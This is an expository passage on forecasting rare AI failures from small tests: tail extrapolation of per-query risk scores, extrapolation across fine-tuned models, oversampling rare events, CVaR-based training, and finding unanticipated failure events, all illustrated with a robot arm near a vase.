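Jones and colleagues estimate the worst behavior in a large deployment from a much smaller test in which nothing may have gone wrong. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b,

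and extend it to rarer queries. On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. Two more steps bring it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the riskiest query in 100,000 would have about a 1 in 60 chance.

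They tested this on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

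The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Estimates based on ten scores also depend heavily on chance. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) recommends checking whether a fitted tail matches the data and whether it remains stable when the cutoff for "highest scores" changes.

A more basic problem arises if the test lacks a rare kind of input. The arm's score might be how close it comes to hitting something in each episode. If no test episode includes a vase, the line describes only near misses with other objects. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows mathematically that missing inputs of this kind can make the forecast much too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts underestimated how likely a model was to begin with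 an offensive word for all eleven models tested.

They therefore trained the systems themselves to be easier to forecast. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in a grid, and about 0.15 percent of the layouts contained many traps. A test set of 96 layouts usually had no trap layouts, while a deployment of 1,920 had about three. Training the agent to be easier to forecast reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for higher return on the same layouts reduced it by a factor of 15. With a simple correction to the forecast, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively. Both kinds of training used examples of the trap layouts, so someone had to know about them or collect enough data to include them.

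Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate across models instead of queries. They calculate how fine-tuning changed the probability of each token, then reverse that change and keep going in the same direction past the original model until failures are common. From about 1,000 responses at that point, they measure the failure rate and how steeply it changes, and extend the trend back to the fine-tuned model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for rates down to a few in 100,000.

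In the same comparison, importance sampling went wrong on a coding task where the amplified model produced none of the failing programs that the fine-tuned model wrote. Reweighting the amplified model's failures gave an estimate that was 1.3 percent of the true rate, while extrapolation gave one that was 131 percent. Extrapolation was also inaccurate at times, with one estimate at 12 percent of the true rate and another at five times the true rate.

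### Changing what training maximizes

Designers can use the same methods in training, but some change which policy is best. Suppose a careful arm always earns 1, while a careless one saves time worth 0.002 per episode and loses 1 whenever a vase is within reach. The table compares the two under four objectives.

| Objective | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return, vase in 1 of 1,000 episodes | 1 | 1.001 |
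| Expected return, vase in half of episodes | 1 | 0.502 |
| The same, with weights p/q | 1 | 1.001 |
| Average of the worst 10 percent of episodes | 1 | 0.992 |

The original objective wrongly ranks the careless arm higher. Putting the vase in half of the training episodes reverses the ranking, because the vase then counts 500 times as much. This is similar to raising the penalty, and it can make the arm too cautious if the right penalty for a broken vase is only 1.

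Correcting the weights restores the original objective, including its wrong preference. The correction is useful when that objective is right but the event is rare in training. A batch of 1,000 ordinary episodes has a 37 percent chance of containing no vase, while an oversampled batch of the same size contains about 500 episodes with one. However, doubling the weight on the other episodes makes their contribution noisier.

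Oversampling without the correction also addresses the near-tie in the theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. If the vase appears in half of the episodes, a policy that ignores it can no longer score within 0.01 of the best.

The last row of the table is an example of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share α of episodes. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, define it as

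CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫₀^α VaR_x dx,

where VaR_x, the value at risk, is the return that separates the worst share x of episodes from the rest. For the careless arm, this works out to 1.002 − 0.001/α as long as α is at least 0.001. It is below 1 for any α under 0.5, so all of these objectives favor the careful arm.

One of Mead and colleagues' test environments shows how far the best policy for expected return can differ from the best policy for CVaR. A player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80 percent chance of winning the amount staked. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected total, about 268 tokens, but loses everything in 74 percent of games. The worst 20 percent of games then average zero, while never betting guarantees 16 tokens, so the best policy for CVaR has to bet more cautiously.

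CVaR creates ties of its own, because it ignores differences outside the worst episodes. Two arms with the same worst 5 percent score equally even if one does better in all the others. Common failures can also fill the worst episodes, so that the rare event barely affects CVaR. For example, the arm might miss its target in 10 percent of episodes and earn 0, the same as it earns for a successful placement that breaks the vase. With α = 0.05 and no time saving, always breaking the vase then lowers CVaR by only 0.002. Raising the penalty for the vase to 2 makes breaking it worse than missing, and the drop in CVaR grows to 0.022.

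Training on CVaR is also less efficient. With α = 0.05, the standard method discards 95 percent of episodes, including successes the policy could learn from. If the remaining returns are all equally bad, the gradient is zero. Mead and colleagues instead keep every episode but count any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that this has the same optimum if the cap equals the best policy's VaR_α, which the algorithm must estimate during training. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a term that lets the policy learn from the discarded episodes too.

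None of these methods helps if the reward doesn't depend on whether the vase breaks. If an arm gets a reward of 1 for placing the glass even when it breaks the vase, its return will be the same in every oversampled episode, and its worst episodes will be the ones where it misses the target.

### When nobody knows which event to look for

These methods seem to require testers to know the event in advance. For example, a tester who never thinks of a vase will not put one within the arm's reach. D'Amour and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they argue that such tests have to suit each application.

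Testers can recognize some events without knowing what harm they might cause. A simulator can report each new pair of bodies that touch, a tool's description can mark its effect as destructive, and the training program detects when an episode ends. Testers can start episodes just before any of these events. They still have to judge the outcome, but they can do it by listing what is allowed, as SABench does with authorized writes, instead of everything that could go wrong.

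Comparing copies trained with different seeds can also reveal events that nobody listed. In D'Amour and colleagues' study, pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary test images and 51 percent of photographs of objects in unusual settings. Testers can measure disagreement without knowing the right answer, so they could run several copies through varied situations and inspect the situations where the copies behave differently. This method will miss any event that all the copies mishandle in the same way.

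Another option is to direct tests toward unfamiliar situations. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues' predictor gives higher failure probabilities to starting conditions unlike any it has seen, so the search tries them sooner. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses first-round test results and similarities between prompts to decide which prompts to run again. Both approaches need a way to recognize a failure, but not a list of the situations that cause it.

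The objection is strongest when the situation appears in neither the tests nor the training data. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if a model's scores on common inputs provide little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecast from the common inputs can work. Random tests under realistic conditions still give an upper bound of 3/N on how often such situations lead to a noticeable failure.
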